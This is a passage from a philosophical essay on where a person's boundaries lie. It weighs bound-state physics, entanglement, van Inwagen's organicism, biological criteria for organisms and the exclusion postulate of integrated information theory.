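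The bound-state criterion needs an amendment for larger objects. Three quarks share a bound state in a proton, and the proton shares another with the electron in a hydrogen atom. But the strong force that binds the quarks doesn't act on electrons, so McKenzie and Muller count the quarks as parts of the atom only indirectly, through the proton. Waechter and Ladyman's *In Defence of Ordinary Objects and a Naturalistic Answer to the Special Composition Question* (2019) similarly requires a chain of bound states. Most of Ana's atoms are connected to one another by such chains, since each bonds directly with only a few neighbours.

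Calosi doubts that the results match common sense as well as McKenzie and Muller claim. On their account, a jacket and trousers don't compose a suit, because they can be any distance apart, and 52 cards don't compose a deck. McKenzie and Muller reply that the unity of a suit is conventional and that a theory of composition need not cover it. Calosi answers that they assert this without argument. Their reply would be reasonable if we already knew which unities were conventional, but that is part of what the theory should establish.

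### A person standing on the Earth

Suppose Ana weighs 70 kilograms. The energy needed to remove her from the Earth's surface to an infinite distance, ignoring air resistance and the Earth's rotation, is her mass times surface gravity times the Earth's radius:

70 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 6.37 × 10⁶ m ≈ 4.4 × 10⁹ joules.

Ana has far less kinetic energy than she would need to escape the Earth, so she and the Earth share a bound state. Like other bound systems, they have less mass together than they would have apart, by about 49 micrograms. The rule therefore implies that Ana and the Earth compose something.

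McKenzie and Muller accept that the Earth and everything bound to it compose an object. A rocket stops being part of it when it exceeds escape velocity. This doesn't prevent Ana from being an object too. But Calosi argues that the rule also allows much stranger objects. The two halves of a trout-turkey may compose nothing by themselves, but both are bound to the Earth, so there is a trout-turkey-Earth. One could reply that only the complete bound system, the Earth with everything on it, composes an object. Calosi answers that the Earth together with any selection of these things is also in a bound state, though a different one.

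In *Physical Composition by Bonding*, Husmann and Näger (2018) try to avoid such objects by using bond strength. On their view, some things compose a physical body if bonds of at least a certain strength link them all, directly or through a chain, and none of them has a bond that strong with anything outside. The threshold for each body is the strength of its weakest bond. They think this separates a coffee mug from the Earth, because the bonds within the mug are stronger than its gravitational bond with the Earth.

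The numbers don't support this if the Earth counts as a single thing. The first three values in the table are Husmann and Näger's, and the last two come from the formula that gave Ana's 4.4 billion joules. All are in kilojoules per mole, meaning per 6.02 × 10²³ bonds.

| Bond | Binding energy (kJ/mol) |
|---|---|
| Electron and proton in a hydrogen atom | 1,310 |
| Two carbon atoms in a molecule | 348 |
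| Two neighbouring water molecules | 19 |
| A water molecule and the Earth (gravity) | about 1,130 |
| A carbon atom and the Earth (gravity) | about 750 |

Removing a water molecule from the Earth takes far more energy than separating it from its neighbour. So any energy threshold low enough to count Ana's water molecules as bound to each other also counts them as bound to the Earth, and Ana doesn't qualify as a separate body.

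Husmann and Näger could exclude Ana's bond to the Earth by counting only bonds between individual particles, since no single particle in the Earth can hold one of hers. But that rule would also exclude the solar system, which they want to count as an object, because no single particle in the Sun can hold one of the Earth's. They could instead measure force. The hydrogen bond between two water molecules resists separation with roughly a million billion times the force of gravity on either one. Overcoming gravity takes more energy only because it keeps pulling over thousands of kilometres. Measuring force would give the expected boundary around Ana, but nothing in physics makes force a better measure of unity than energy.

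### The pacemaker and the phone

Even if we leave out the Earth, the bound-state answer doesn't give Ana a single boundary. McKenzie and Muller's version allows one object that includes her pacemaker and another that leaves it out, because the parts of each are bound together.

Husmann and Näger's version is stricter. They count confinement as a kind of bonding, so a ball in a closed box is bound to the box. Ana's tissue confines the pacemaker in a similar way, and her vessels confine her blood. If her tissue holds the device at least as firmly as her vessels hold her blood, any threshold that includes the blood also includes the device. There is then a body consisting of Ana and the pacemaker, but none consisting of everything in it except the pacemaker. A bullet lodged in her shoulder would be included for the same reason, because the rule depends on how firmly her body holds something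 and not on whether it keeps her alive.

The phone is bound to Ana while she grips it. It may still be bound to her when she puts it down, because everything with mass attracts everything else. Husmann and Näger accept that a billiard ball and the table compose an extremely fragile object partly for this reason. If we ignore all forces except gravity between Ana and the phone, and treat them as points half a metre apart, they are bound as long as they separate at less than about 0.14 millimetres per second. Ana could destroy such a weakly bound object by breathing in, so it is not a promising candidate for a person. Husmann and Näger can correctly reply that it is far less robust than Ana, but they then need to say how robust a boundary must be to matter.

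Bound states can also join two people. Calosi notes that the bound-state answer looks like a precise version of fastening, which van Inwagen illustrates with two people whose fingers become paralysed while they shake hands. If that example refutes fastening, a defender of bound states has to explain why it doesn't refute their view too. Husmann and Näger accept that two people glued together compose a new physical body, but deny that they compose a new organism. This answer is consistent, but it means that the boundary of a physical body need not be the boundary of a person.

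### Entangled pairs

Quantum mechanics describes another way for things to form a unit. Two electrons in the *singlet state* have the joint spin state

|ψ⟩ = (|↑↓⟩ − |↓↑⟩) / √2,

where the first arrow in each pair stands for the first electron's spin and the second arrow for the second electron's. If physicists measure both spins along the same direction, they will find up-down half the time and down-up half the time, but never two ups or two downs.

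The state is *entangled*, which means that it can't be described by giving each electron its own state. Suppose it could, with the first electron in the state a|↑⟩ + b|↓⟩ and the second in c|↑⟩ + d|↓⟩. The joint state would then include |↑↑⟩ with the coefficient ac. Since two ups never occur, a or c must be zero. But if a is zero, up-down can't occur, and if c is zero, down-up can't occur, whereas the entangled state allows both.

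When two electrons are entangled in the singlet state, measuring their spins along the same axis never gives matching results, though each electron gives "up" half the time. Two unrelated electrons could also each give "up" half the time, but their results would match in half of the trials. So the state of each electron taken alone, together with the distance between them, doesn't determine how the pair will behave. On the usual interpretation, neither electron has a definite spin before measurement, whereas a glove in a closed box is already left- or right-handed before anyone opens it.

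One could take this to show that the entangled pair is a whole with a property of its own, total spin zero. Entanglement would then be sufficient for composition, and, as Calosi notes, entangled particles that don't form a bound state would be a counterexample to the bound-state answer. McKenzie and Muller themselves describe such a case, in which an atom emits two entangled photons that fly apart and never form a bound state.

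They nevertheless reject the view that things compose something if and only if they are entangled. Interacting things become entangled, and since gravity and electromagnetism have unlimited range, strictly speaking everything interacts with everything else. The entanglement view therefore amounts to universalism, which they had hoped to avoid. This shows that the view isn't moderate, but it doesn't show that the view is false. They also argue that scientists could recognise planetary systems as composite without knowing anything about their quantum states. That is a better reason to think that entanglement isn't what people ordinarily mean when they call something a whole.

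### The priority of the cosmos

Jonathan Schaffer draws a different conclusion from entanglement. He defends *priority monism*, the view that the universe as a whole is the one basic thing. Other things, including Ana, also exist, but they depend on the universe. If the whole universe is one entangled system, complete descriptions of each particle by itself would leave out something that a description of the whole would include. This is a reason to treat the whole as basic.

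But entanglement doesn't stop at Ana's skin, and priority monism privileges only the boundary around the whole cosmos. A priority monist who thinks persons matter in their own right needs some further fact about the part of the cosmos we call Ana.

A nihilist has to deny that the entangled pair is a whole. Brenner (2018), in *Science and the Special Composition Question*, suggests that the two electrons *collectively* have total spin zero, without composing a further thing that has that spin. Schaffer objects that systems with different numbers of members can have the same total spin, but a relation among three things can't be the same as a relation between two. Brenner answers that "have total spin zero" can apply to any number of things, as "surround" does.

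This answer seems coherent, but it conflicts with Sider's aim of keeping plural predicates out of his fundamental theory. He could exclude a plural predicate for pain by doubting that pain is fundamental, but it is harder to doubt that the joint state of two electrons is fundamental.

Brenner finds another argument for wholes more promising. If two cheques have the same signature, we infer that one person signed both. Similarly, a single whole might explain why the two electrons always give opposite results. Brenner replies that different features of one particle, such as a neutron's spin and its path, can also be entangled. Since a spin and a path aren't objects, they don't compose a whole that could explain the correlation. He thinks it would be ad hoc to demand a whole in only one case. But a believer in wholes could say that the neutron is the single thing whose state explains the correlation,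 and that the electron pair plays the same role. Brenner denies that an object can explain its own properties in this way, so the two sides disagree about explanation more than about physics.

### More than one kind of unity

Calosi suggests that physics may describe several ways of forming a whole, and that we need not choose among them. On one version of his proposal, things that compose something form a *bound whole* if they share a bound state and an *entangled whole* if they are entangled. A universalist could then say that the paralysed handshake turns an existing fusion into a new kind of whole.

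These distinctions do not depend on human agreement. Hydrogen had a binding energy of 13.6 electronvolts before there were any physicists. But the different kinds of unity favour different boundaries. Ana is separate from the ground she stands on if the criterion is force, bound to the planet if it is energy, and connected to far more than the planet if it is entanglement.

We can't tell from physics which kind of unity makes something an agent. Husmann and Näger concede that their criterion can't distinguish a corpse from a sleeping man, and add life as a second condition for composition. Hermida and Ladyman (2022), in *Living Objects*, keep bound states as the only condition and use life to pick out which of the resulting objects are organisms. Either way, something other than binding energy has to distinguish Ana asleep from Ana just after her death, when nearly all the bonds in her body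 are as strong as before.

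## What biology shows: lives, organisms and their edges

Van Inwagen thinks the difference between Ana asleep and Ana just after her death is that her atoms have stopped carrying on a life. Having found no physical bond that could explain composition, he defended organicism in *Material Beings* (1990), the view that two or more things compose something if and only if their activity constitutes a life. In *Metaphysical Language, Ordinary Language and Peter van Inwagen's Material Beings*, Nolan calls the book immensely important but says hardly any metaphysicians accept its central conclusion.

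### What a life is

A life, in van Inwagen's sense, is a biological process that constantly takes in new matter and expels old matter. In one of his examples, a woman drinks tea with sugar in it. A carbon atom in the sugar passes through her gut into her blood, reaches a muscle that burns the sugar, and leaves in her breath a few minutes later, having been part of her for some of that time.

Van Inwagen leaves the exact definition of life to biologists, but Atkinson (2016), in *A Reply to Anders' 'Mind, Mortality and Material Being'*, identifies three conditions that van Inwagen places on it. First, a life is well-individuated, so it is reasonably clear whether a life observed today is the same as one observed last year. Second, it is self-maintaining, unlike a jet of water in a fountain, which needs a pump. Third, it is "jealous", which means that the same things can't constitute two lives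 at once. Waves aren't jealous, since two waves crossing a lake can pass through the same water.

A hurricane seems to nearly meet all three conditions. It has a name and a track, it draws in warm air and expels it, and two hurricanes don't share all their air. Van Inwagen can exclude hurricanes because they aren't biological processes, but then the three conditions don't explain why lives create objects and storms don't, and the explanation depends on what biologists mean by life.

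Van Inwagen also applies a version of the argument about Scatter and the table to organisms. Nearly all the atoms that composed Ana ten years ago have since left her. Van Inwagen thinks a universalist should say that the same atoms always compose the same object, in which case these atoms still compose Ana. But he guesses that such atoms now form a thin shell around the Earth, about eight thousand miles across, while Ana is sitting in her chair. *More van Inwagen* (2001) points out that a universalist can again reply that the atoms once composed two things at once.

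### What organicism denies

Organicism implies that every material object is either a simple or a living thing, so there are no tables, computers, statues, ships, grains of sand or planets. There are no severed hands either. The cells in a severed hand may live for some hours, and each of them is an object, but they don't carry on a life together. For the same reason, there are no hearts, brains or attached hands. Ana's parts are simples and living cells.

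Van Inwagen compares saying "There is a table" to saying "The sun is rising". Sider (1993), in *Van Inwagen and the Possibility of Gunk*, explains that the sentence about the table is strictly false, but we use it in place of a complicated truth about the small things arranged where the table seems to be. *Tollensing van Inwagen* answers that artefacts are everywhere, so we should take the argument against them to refute its least plausible premise. This is reasonable if we are more confident of tables than of every premise. Van Inwagen's judgement that gluing two people's hands together creates nothing new is plausible, but probably no more so than the existence of tables.

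Carmichael's proposal sets separate conditions for bricks and for organisms, so it would keep both judgements. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, van Inwagen rejected such answers because he thought they would stop parthood from being transitive. If a bearing is part of a wheel and the wheel is part of a car, the bearing should be part of the car, but a list of separate conditions might not guarantee this. Silva and Carmichael have since argued that a well-designed list can guarantee it.

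Organicism is more selective about Ana's eight candidate boundaries than bound states were. It excludes her phone, however tightly she grips it, because the phone's atoms take no part in her life. Her pacemaker is a harder case. According to organicism, there is strictly no pacemaker, only atoms arranged pacemakerwise, and it is unclear whether those atoms take part in her life. They help to keep it going, but the device looks like a tool because her metabolism didn't put the atoms there and doesn't renew them, and when the battery runs down a surgeon has to replace it. But if her heart would stop without the device, counting it as outside her makes her life depend on something like the fountain's pump. Van Inwagen can't mean that a life needs nothing from outside, since everyone needs air, but his conditions don't specify which kinds of outside help are acceptable.

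Each of Ana's gut bacteria has its own life and is therefore an object. Jealousy only rules out two lives for the same collection of atoms, so it doesn't prevent a bacterium from being part of her. Her own cells are alive too. The atoms in one cell constitute that cell's life, while a different collection, made up of those atoms and trillions of others, constitutes hers. The bacteria could be parts of Ana in the same way, if they take part in her life as her cells do.

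### From thinking to organisms

Van Inwagen's case for organisms begins with himself. Atkinson, drawing on Paul Anders's account, describes an argument that goes roughly as follows:

1. I am thinking, so I exist.
2. I am a material thing.
3. Thinking requires organised interaction among parts, so no simple can think.
4. So I am a composite object.

The argument is meant to refute nihilism, and its most disputed assumption is that thinking needs a single thinker, which Sider denies. Even if it succeeds, it shows only that composite thinkers exist. Oak trees don't think, so van Inwagen needs a further step to reach all organisms, which is to explain what unites a thinker's parts. Life is a good candidate because Ana's life continues while her atoms come and go, and if life unites her atoms, it would be strange if it didn't unite an oak's. This is an inference to the best available condition,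 so someone with a better condition could accept the argument about thinking without accepting that oaks exist.

Merricks accepts fewer composite objects than van Inwagen does. He accepts conscious beings because he thinks they cause things that their parts, working together, do not. His test gives no reason to accept an oak or a bacterium, since its atoms seem able to do everything it does. In *The Naive Conception of Material Objects*, Korman (2007) groups him with van Inwagen among the eliminativists, who deny that there are statues and stones.

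Neither exception seems entirely stable. Van Inwagen's best evidence for composition is thinking, but he uses life to decide how far a thinker extends. If something without a life ever thought, his argument from thinking would imply that it existed, but organicism would deny this. He would have to rule out such thinkers in advance. Merricks doesn't have this problem, but he has more trouble explaining why Ana reaches down to her feet. If she exists because of what she causes by thinking, an object the size of her brain seems sufficient. Van Inwagen can include her feet because her brain directs a life in which they take part. Merricks could borrow this explanation, but he would then be relying on life to set her boundary while denying that life unites an oak.

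### Borderline and frozen lives

Because lives begin and end gradually, van Inwagen had to accept vague existence, and did so reluctantly. He thought any plausible restriction on composition would have this result, because it would depend on causal relations, which are always vague. He found the theory that all vagueness comes from language very attractive, but he recalled that philosophers had once felt equally sure that all necessity came from language. According to Nolan, the last two chapters of *Material Beings* defend replacing classical logic with a three-valued logic.

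A different difficulty arises when a life stops and starts again. Tardigrades, animals less than a millimetre long, can survive drying and freezing by shutting down their metabolism. Van Inwagen imagines freezing a cat to almost absolute zero without damaging it. He distinguishes a *suspended* life, which can resume because the atoms have kept their arrangement, from a *disrupted* one, which can't. He estimates that 15 minutes of decay at room temperature after a natural death is enough to disrupt a life.

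Van Inwagen was inclined to say that the frozen cat is still alive, since its particles are still interacting. Skowronski, in *Cryptobiosis and Composition*, finds this unconvincing because the particles in a frozen corpse interact too. For readers who think the cat isn't alive, van Inwagen offered an amended condition, on which things compose something if their activity constitutes *or results from* a life. Skowronski objects by imagining a scientist who prints an exact copy of the frozen cat. The copy has no earlier life, so the amended condition counts the original as an object but not the copy, even though no examination could tell them apart.

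Skowronski thinks the cats' histories can't justify this difference, because where atoms came from shouldn't matter. He proposes that things compose something if and only if they are *disposed* to carry on a life. They must be disposed to do so in their present arrangement, or a heap of the cat's separated atoms would qualify, since someone could reassemble them. His proposal handles both cats, but its boundaries are vague. Someone whose heart stopped a minute ago would probably live if a doctor restarted it, but after an hour she almost certainly would not. Better medicine might move that line without any change in her body, unless we settle which kinds of help count.

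### If organisms are made of gunk

Sider aimed his 1993 objection from the possibility of gunk mainly at organicism. He imagined a lifeless world made entirely of gunk, in which some of the matter forms a giant sphere. The sphere isn't a simple and isn't alive, so organicism implies that it doesn't exist. Like the nihilist, van Inwagen can't say that there are simples arranged spherewise instead, so he has to say that the world contains no material objects.

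Sider kept life out of his example for simplicity, but adding it makes the problem worse. Suppose Ana's electrons and quarks divide without end. Her cells are alive, but the molecules inside them are neither alive nor simple, so according to organicism they don't exist. Then there is nothing to compose her cells or Ana herself.

Van Inwagen assumes that all matter consists of simples. Sider replied that this assumption would have to be *necessarily* true, although it looks like something for physicists to discover. Van Inwagen also can't easily limit organicism to worlds with simples. If another condition for composition is acceptable in a gunky world, we can ask why it isn't acceptable here, since he doesn't mention gunk in any of his objections to rival conditions. Van Inwagen could borrow the reply Sider later gave on behalf of nihilism, but that reply doesn't help if our own matter turns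 out to be gunk.

### Four criteria for an organism

Van Inwagen left the account of life to biologists, but they don't agree on what a single organism is. Wolfe (2010) notes definitions of an organism as a biological individual, as a living being and as a self-organising metabolic system, and adds that some writers have denied that there are organisms. Four criteria are common in the debate:

- On the *metabolic* criterion, parts belong to one organism if they maintain themselves together by exchanging matter and energy. This is closest to van Inwagen's idea of a life.
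- On the *immunological* criterion, which the philosopher Thomas Pradeu has defended, an organism includes the connected living parts that its immune system monitors and tolerates.
- On the *reproductive* criterion, an organism is something that makes new things of its own kind, often from a single cell such as a fertilised egg.
- On the *evolutionary* criterion, an organism is a unit on which natural selection acts as a whole, with little competition among its parts.

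The four criteria give nearly the same boundary for a typical adult cat, but different boundaries for more unusual organisms. Some of these differences also appear in people.

The Portuguese man o' war looks like a jellyfish but is a siphonophore, a colony of small bodies called zooids. Some zooids catch prey, some digest it and others reproduce. Each zooid corresponds to an animal that lives alone in related species. But they all bud from one fertilised egg, share food through a common cavity, and can't survive long apart. The colony meets the metabolic, reproductive and evolutionary criteria for an individual better than a zooid does. A biologist who calls each zooid an individual relies on its ancestry and anatomy.

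Pando, a stand of quaking aspen in Utah, has about 47,000 trunks over some 43 hectares, all from one seed. The trunks grew from a shared root system, but each makes its own sugar, and some root connections may have broken. Whether Pando is one organism or thousands depends on whether a new trunk counts as growth or as offspring. In 1977 the ecologist Daniel Janzen argued that for evolutionary purposes a whole clone of dandelions or aphids is one individual, and by the same reasoning Pando would be one individual too. Under a metabolic criterion, each group of trunks that still share roots might instead be a separate organism. The immunological criterion is hard to apply because plants have no immune cells that move through the whole body.

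A lichen consists of a fungus living with algae or photosynthetic bacteria, which supply it with sugar. The partners form a single metabolic system with a recognisable shape. In many species the fungus reproduces alone, and its offspring need a new partner. Other lichens shed small packets that contain both partners. Two equally well-integrated lichens can therefore differ on the reproductive criterion.

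### The bacteria in Ana's gut

In 2016 Ron Sender, Shai Fuchs and Ron Milo estimated that a 70-kilogram man has about 38 trillion bacteria and 30 trillion human cells. Their estimate replaced the popular claim that bacteria outnumber human cells ten to one. The bacteria weigh only about 0.2 kilograms, or 0.3% of his body weight. In 2023 Ian Hatton and colleagues raised the estimate of human cells to about 36 trillion for a man of that weight, and gave 28 trillion for a 60-kilogram woman.

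We can't work out where Ana ends from these numbers. Most human cells are red blood cells, which have no nucleus, and if we count only the human cells with nuclei, bacteria again outnumber them by roughly ten to one. A single bowel movement could also change whether human or bacterial cells are more numerous, as Sender and his colleagues remarked, but nobody would conclude that it changes what kind of thing Ana is.

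The bacteria's activity is more relevant. They break down fibre that Ana can't digest and release small fatty acids that her cells use for energy, so they take some part in her metabolism. But laboratory mice can live without any bacteria, so this contribution isn't necessary for life, although the mice's immune systems develop abnormally. Ana's immune system mostly tolerates the bacteria while they stay in the gut and attacks them if they enter her blood. On the immunological criterion, a bacterium could therefore move from inside her boundary to outside it by passing from her gut into her blood.

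The reproductive and evolutionary criteria mostly exclude the bacteria. The bacteria divide independently, and although Ana would pass some of them to a child, the child would acquire many others elsewhere. A strain that spreads faster by making her ill can still do well. Mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in her cells, also descend from free-living bacteria, but they can no longer live alone, and children inherit them through the egg. All four criteria now include them. The change must have taken many generations, with no obvious moment at which two organisms became one.

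### Pregnancy

Barry Smith and Berit Brogaard have argued that a foetus is inside its mother as a tub of yogurt is inside a refrigerator, contained in her but not part of her. Elselijn Kingma argues that it is part of her until birth. A tub has a gap all around it, but the umbilical cord connects the foetus to the placenta, which has grown into the wall of the womb. The mother's body also supplies the foetus with oxygen, removes its waste and regulates its temperature, and her immune system tolerates it.

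A defender of containment can reply that the foetus has its own heart and circulation, that its blood normally stays separate from Ana's, and that the placenta develops mainly from the embryo. These facts suggest that there are two organisms, but not that neither can be part of the other. Ana's cells are organisms on van Inwagen's view and are still parts of her. Organicism therefore allows the foetus to be both an organism and a part of Ana, without establishing that it is both. If it is, a baby just before birth may be a person who is part of another person, and a rule for counting people that ignores overlapping candidates would miss one of them.

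The reproductive criterion favours counting mother and foetus as two organisms, because pregnancy produces a second one. The evolutionary criterion also favours two. Hormones from the placenta make the mother's body respond less to insulin, which leaves more sugar in her blood for the foetus. David Haig explains this as a genetic conflict, in which selection on genes active in the foetus favours a larger transfer of nutrients than selection on the mother's genes does. Birth doesn't completely separate the two, because some foetal cells can remain in the mother's body for decades.

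Organicism also raises the question of when Ana's own life began. Van Inwagen argues that a zygote, the single cell formed at fertilisation, ceases to exist when it divides, because neither of the two new cells is identical to it. Critics reply that a zygote already organises and maintains itself, which is what he requires of a life. If division is part of the zygote's life, the zygote could survive as a two-celled organism. Whether it does depends on how closely the two cells must work together to carry on one life, and his three conditions set no threshold for this.

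### Where the criteria agree

| Case | Metabolic | Immunological | Reproductive | Evolutionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man o' war | One colony | Probably one colony | One colony | One colony |
| Pando | One for each connected group of trunks | Hard to apply | One or thousands | One clone |
| Lichen | One partnership | Hard to apply | Varies by species | Mostly separate partners |
| Ana's gut bacteria | Partly inside | Inside while tolerated | Outside | Mostly outside |
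| Foetus | Inside Ana, on Kingma's view | Inside while tolerated | Separate | Separate |
| Pacemaker | Disputed | Outside, since it isn't living | Outside | Outside |
| Phone | Outside | Outside | Outside | Outside |

Four criteria that biologists use for different purposes all exclude the phone and include the great majority of Ana's own cells. Neither result depends on what anyone finds convenient, so biology supports an objective difference between Ana and Ana-plus-phone. It gives much less support to a single boundary around her. The facts about digestion, tolerance and inheritance are all objective, but they mark different boundaries, and a doctor treating an infection and a biologist studying evolution have good reasons to use different ones.

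An organicist could insist on the metabolic criterion because it describes what keeps a living thing alive. The aspen and the pacemaker would still be hard cases, but having hard cases under one criterion is better than having four criteria. But biologists don't prefer the metabolic criterion for every purpose, so the organicist needs a philosophical reason to think that metabolism, but not selection, creates objects.

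### Measuring individuality

David Krakauer and colleagues tried in 2020 to replace such lists with a measurement. In their information theory of individuality, an individual is a collection that carries information from its own past into its future. Let S be the state of the candidate, E the state of its environment, and S′ the candidate's state a moment later. Write I(X; Y) for the information that X gives about Y, measured in bits. Then

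I(S, E; S′) = I(S; S′) + I(E; S′ | S).

The first term on the right is what we can learn about the candidate's future from its past alone. The second is what the environment adds once we know that past.

Suppose S and E can each be on or off, independently and with equal chances. If the candidate keeps its state, the first term is one bit and the second is zero. If it copies its environment, the first is zero and the second is one. Suppose instead that it turns on exactly when S and E differ. We then can't predict its future at all from its past alone, but we can predict it completely from its past and the environment together. Krakauer and his colleagues distinguish three forms of individual along these lines. Organisms depend mainly on their own past. Colonial individuals, such as ant colonies, depend on continuing interaction with their surroundings. Driven individuals, such as tornadoes,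 depend mainly on their environment.

This approach doesn't require a skin or a shared genome, so it could apply to lichens and siphonophores as easily as to cats. It also allows individuality to come in degrees, which fits the history of mitochondria. But it doesn't pick out Ana's boundary by itself. Adding variables to a candidate cannot reduce the total information that its past gives about its future, so Ana-plus-phone scores at least as high as Ana. A phone with 64 gigabytes of storage can retain about 500 billion bits from one second to the next.

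Dividing the total by the number of variables might not help, because the phone's memory is far more stable than most molecules in a cell. The result also depends on which variables someone measures and over what interval. A cardiologist who tracked only Ana's heartbeat would have reason to include the pacemaker and leave out the phone, while someone who tracked whether she kept her appointments might do the opposite.

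## What integrated information theory offers: the exclusion postulate

A cardiologist and an evolutionary biologist can draw different boundaries around Ana because they want to explain different things. But whether her toothache and the sound of a bell belong to the same experience does not seem to depend on what anyone wants to explain. Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004, includes a rule for finding the boundary of whatever has an experience.

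Proponents of IIT start from features that they think every experience must have, and infer what a physical system must be like to have experiences. One of these features is that an experience is definite. Ana sees her whole visual field, not just its left half, and she doesn't also see what is behind her head. The corresponding physical rule, the *exclusion postulate*, is that among overlapping candidate systems, only the one with the most integrated information exists as a conscious entity.

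IIT also has a "composition" postulate, which concerns how the parts of a conscious system give an experience its structure, as when Ana sees a hand lying on a book. It doesn't answer the special composition question of when many things make up one. The exclusion postulate comes much closer to answering that question.

### What a cut destroys

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) describes a system as a set of units that change state in steps. A unit might be a neuron that is either firing or silent. A table of transition probabilities gives the chance that the whole system will go from any one state to any other. To fill in the table, a researcher would have to put the system into every possible state and watch what followed, because merely observing it might reveal correlations that aren't causal. Units have *cause–effect power* if their states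 affect what happens next and depend on what happened before.

Integrated information measures how much of this power a system would lose if we cut it into parts. Here, cutting a connection means replacing its signal with random noise. Let s be the system's current state and s′ the next state that it most strongly selects. The loss on the effect side is

φ = p(s′ | s) × log₂[p(s′ | s) / p_cut(s′ | s)],

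where p_cut is the probability of s′ after the cut. Any negative result counts as zero.

Suppose two units are both on and each copies the other at every step, so both are certain to be on at the next step. If we replace one of the two signals with noise, the unit that receives it is as likely to be off as on, so the probability that both are on falls to 1/2, and the loss is 1 × log₂ 2 = 1. If we replace both signals, the probability falls to 1/4 and the loss is 2. Albantakis and colleagues do a similar calculation for causes, which gives the same numbers here, and take the smaller of the cause and effect values.

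Most systems can be cut in many ways. IIT uses the cut that causes the smallest loss relative to the number of connections it could sever, because something that can be divided with little loss is hardly a single system. In the example, both cuts cause a loss of 1 per connection. Albantakis and colleagues break such ties in favour of the larger total loss, so the pair's integrated information is 2.

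Now suppose the first unit copies the second, but the second is unaffected by the first. Cutting the path from the first to the second would change nothing, so the pair's integrated information would be zero. A system has integrated information only if every part both affects the rest and is affected by the rest.

Adding units to a system can lower its integrated information. This is an advantage over the measure that Krakauer and his colleagues proposed for biological individuals, on which Ana and her phone together scored at least as high as Ana alone. In IIT, a larger system may select its next state less reliably, and it may contain a weak point where a cut does little damage. Ana and her phone affect each other through her eyes and fingers, but a cut between them would presumably do far less damage than a cut through the middle of her cortex.

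### From many candidates to one

The exclusion postulate becomes a procedure with five steps:

1. List every set of units.
2. Calculate the integrated information of each set.
3. Keep the set with the highest value, which IIT calls a *complex*.
4. Discard every other set that shares a unit with it.
5. Repeat with the units that remain.

Albantakis and colleagues illustrate this with three simulated units. A is off, and B and C are on. They give values for three of the seven possible sets:

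| Set | Integrated information | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.04 | Discarded |
| A and B | 0.17 | Complex |
| A, B and C | 0.13 | Discarded |

A and B together have the highest value of all seven sets. The procedure therefore discards the five other sets that include A or B, which leaves only C to consider. The set of all three units is discarded even though it is more integrated than A alone, because it overlaps the more integrated set of A and B.

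In a larger example, the six units of a network together have a value of 0.15, while four of them together have a value of 0.27. The four form the first complex, and the other two form a second, much weaker one. Albantakis and colleagues hold that only the set of four satisfies every requirement for consciousness, although they agree that the six behave as a highly integrated whole. Someone watching the network's behaviour would probably call all six units a single system.

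The boundary depends on the units' state and on whether they are working. In another of their simulations, five units form a complex. A unit that is merely off remains inside, but if someone fixes it in the "off" position so that it can no longer change, it drops out and the complex shrinks to four. Albantakis and colleagues suggest that something similar happens on a large scale in early deep sleep, when connections between groups of neurons may stop having effects. On IIT, the boundary around Ana's conscious self could therefore break up every night, whereas organicism gives her the same boundary whether she is awake or asleep.

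### What would make the boundary objective

Albantakis and colleagues write that existence from a system's own perspective must be "observer-independent and cannot be arbitrary". Ana's toothache hurts whether or not anyone is studying her, so they think the quantities that explain it shouldn't depend on a researcher's choices. They therefore give equal weight to every state the system could be in, rather than extra weight to the states an observer has seen most often.

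If the theory is true, the boundary of a conscious system is objective in the sense defined earlier. It is also sharp. Unlike a sharp cut-off in the hammer series, this boundary can be explained, because there is an exact point at which one set of units comes to have more integrated information than any set that overlaps it. The exclusion postulate would also answer Unger's worry about billions of experiencers. The million candidates for Ana that differ only in loose skin atoms would all contain the same complex, so there would be only one toothache.

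Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, make the stronger claim that only conscious entities genuinely exist. They quote the physicist Erwin Schrödinger, who compared a world without consciousness to "a play before empty benches". In their view, tables and planets are probably *extrinsic* entities, which exist only for something else.

This claim resembles nihilism. Complexes never overlap, so no complex is part of another. If only complexes exist, nothing has a proper part that also exists, and Ana's conscious self is in effect a very large simple. Albantakis and colleagues say that we, and not our neurons, cause our willed actions, because only what truly exists can cause anything. The overdetermination argument against baseballs instead treated the parts as the causes and concluded that the whole does not exist. The resemblance to nihilism is imperfect because Tononi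 and Boly also think the contents of an experience genuinely exist as structures within it.

Cea and Signorelli (2025), in *How to be an integrated information theorist without losing your body*, think the stronger claim rests on a confusion. Ana's experience may prove to her that she exists, but it doesn't follow that a thing must have experiences to exist. They propose that the maximum of integrated information should mark which systems are conscious, while anything with causal power can exist. This seems a clear improvement, because it keeps everything in the theory that helps to locate a subject's boundary and also allows Ana's body to exist.

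### Units, background and ties

Someone has to choose the units and the length of a time step before the calculation can begin. In Ana's brain, the units could be neurons, groups of neurons, molecules or atoms, and a step could last a millisecond or a minute. Krakauer's measure has the same problem.

Albantakis and colleagues answer that the right units and time steps, which they call the right *grain*, are also those that give the resulting complex the highest integrated information. A group of small units can count as one large unit only if it is more integrated than any system built from some of its own members. In principle, these rules leave the researcher no choice about which units or time steps to use.

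However, the search has to start from the smallest units, and if matter is gunk, there are none. Albantakis and colleagues ask whether current physics is compatible with a discrete, finite set of basic units, and they list incompatibility among the ways the theory may turn out to be wrong. Adam Barrett and Pedro Mediano argued in 2019 that integrated information is not well defined for physical systems in general.

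Units outside a candidate system cause another difficulty. If C sends signals to A, then what A is likely to do next depends on C, even when we are evaluating only A and B. Albantakis and colleagues treat C as a *background condition*. They hold it in its current state when they calculate effects, and average over the states it may have been in before when they calculate causes. They say that how to treat background conditions properly remains an open question. The choice of treatment affects the values, so it could change which set has the highest one.

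They also regard the treatment of ties as unsettled. If overlapping sets tie for the highest score, their current rule selects the next-highest set that isn't tied. Suppose that A and B together score 0.20, as do B and C, and that all three together score 0.15. The set of all three would then be the complex, even though the principle behind the rule is that "what exists is what exists the most". Exact ties are probably rare in brains, but the example suggests that the principle doesn't always determine an answer.

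None of this shows that the boundary is conventional, because there may be a correct treatment that nobody has found. But if two treatments fitted all the evidence equally well and gave Ana different boundaries, a researcher would have to choose between them, and nobody could yet claim that the resulting boundary was independent of observers.

### From a definite experience to a maximum

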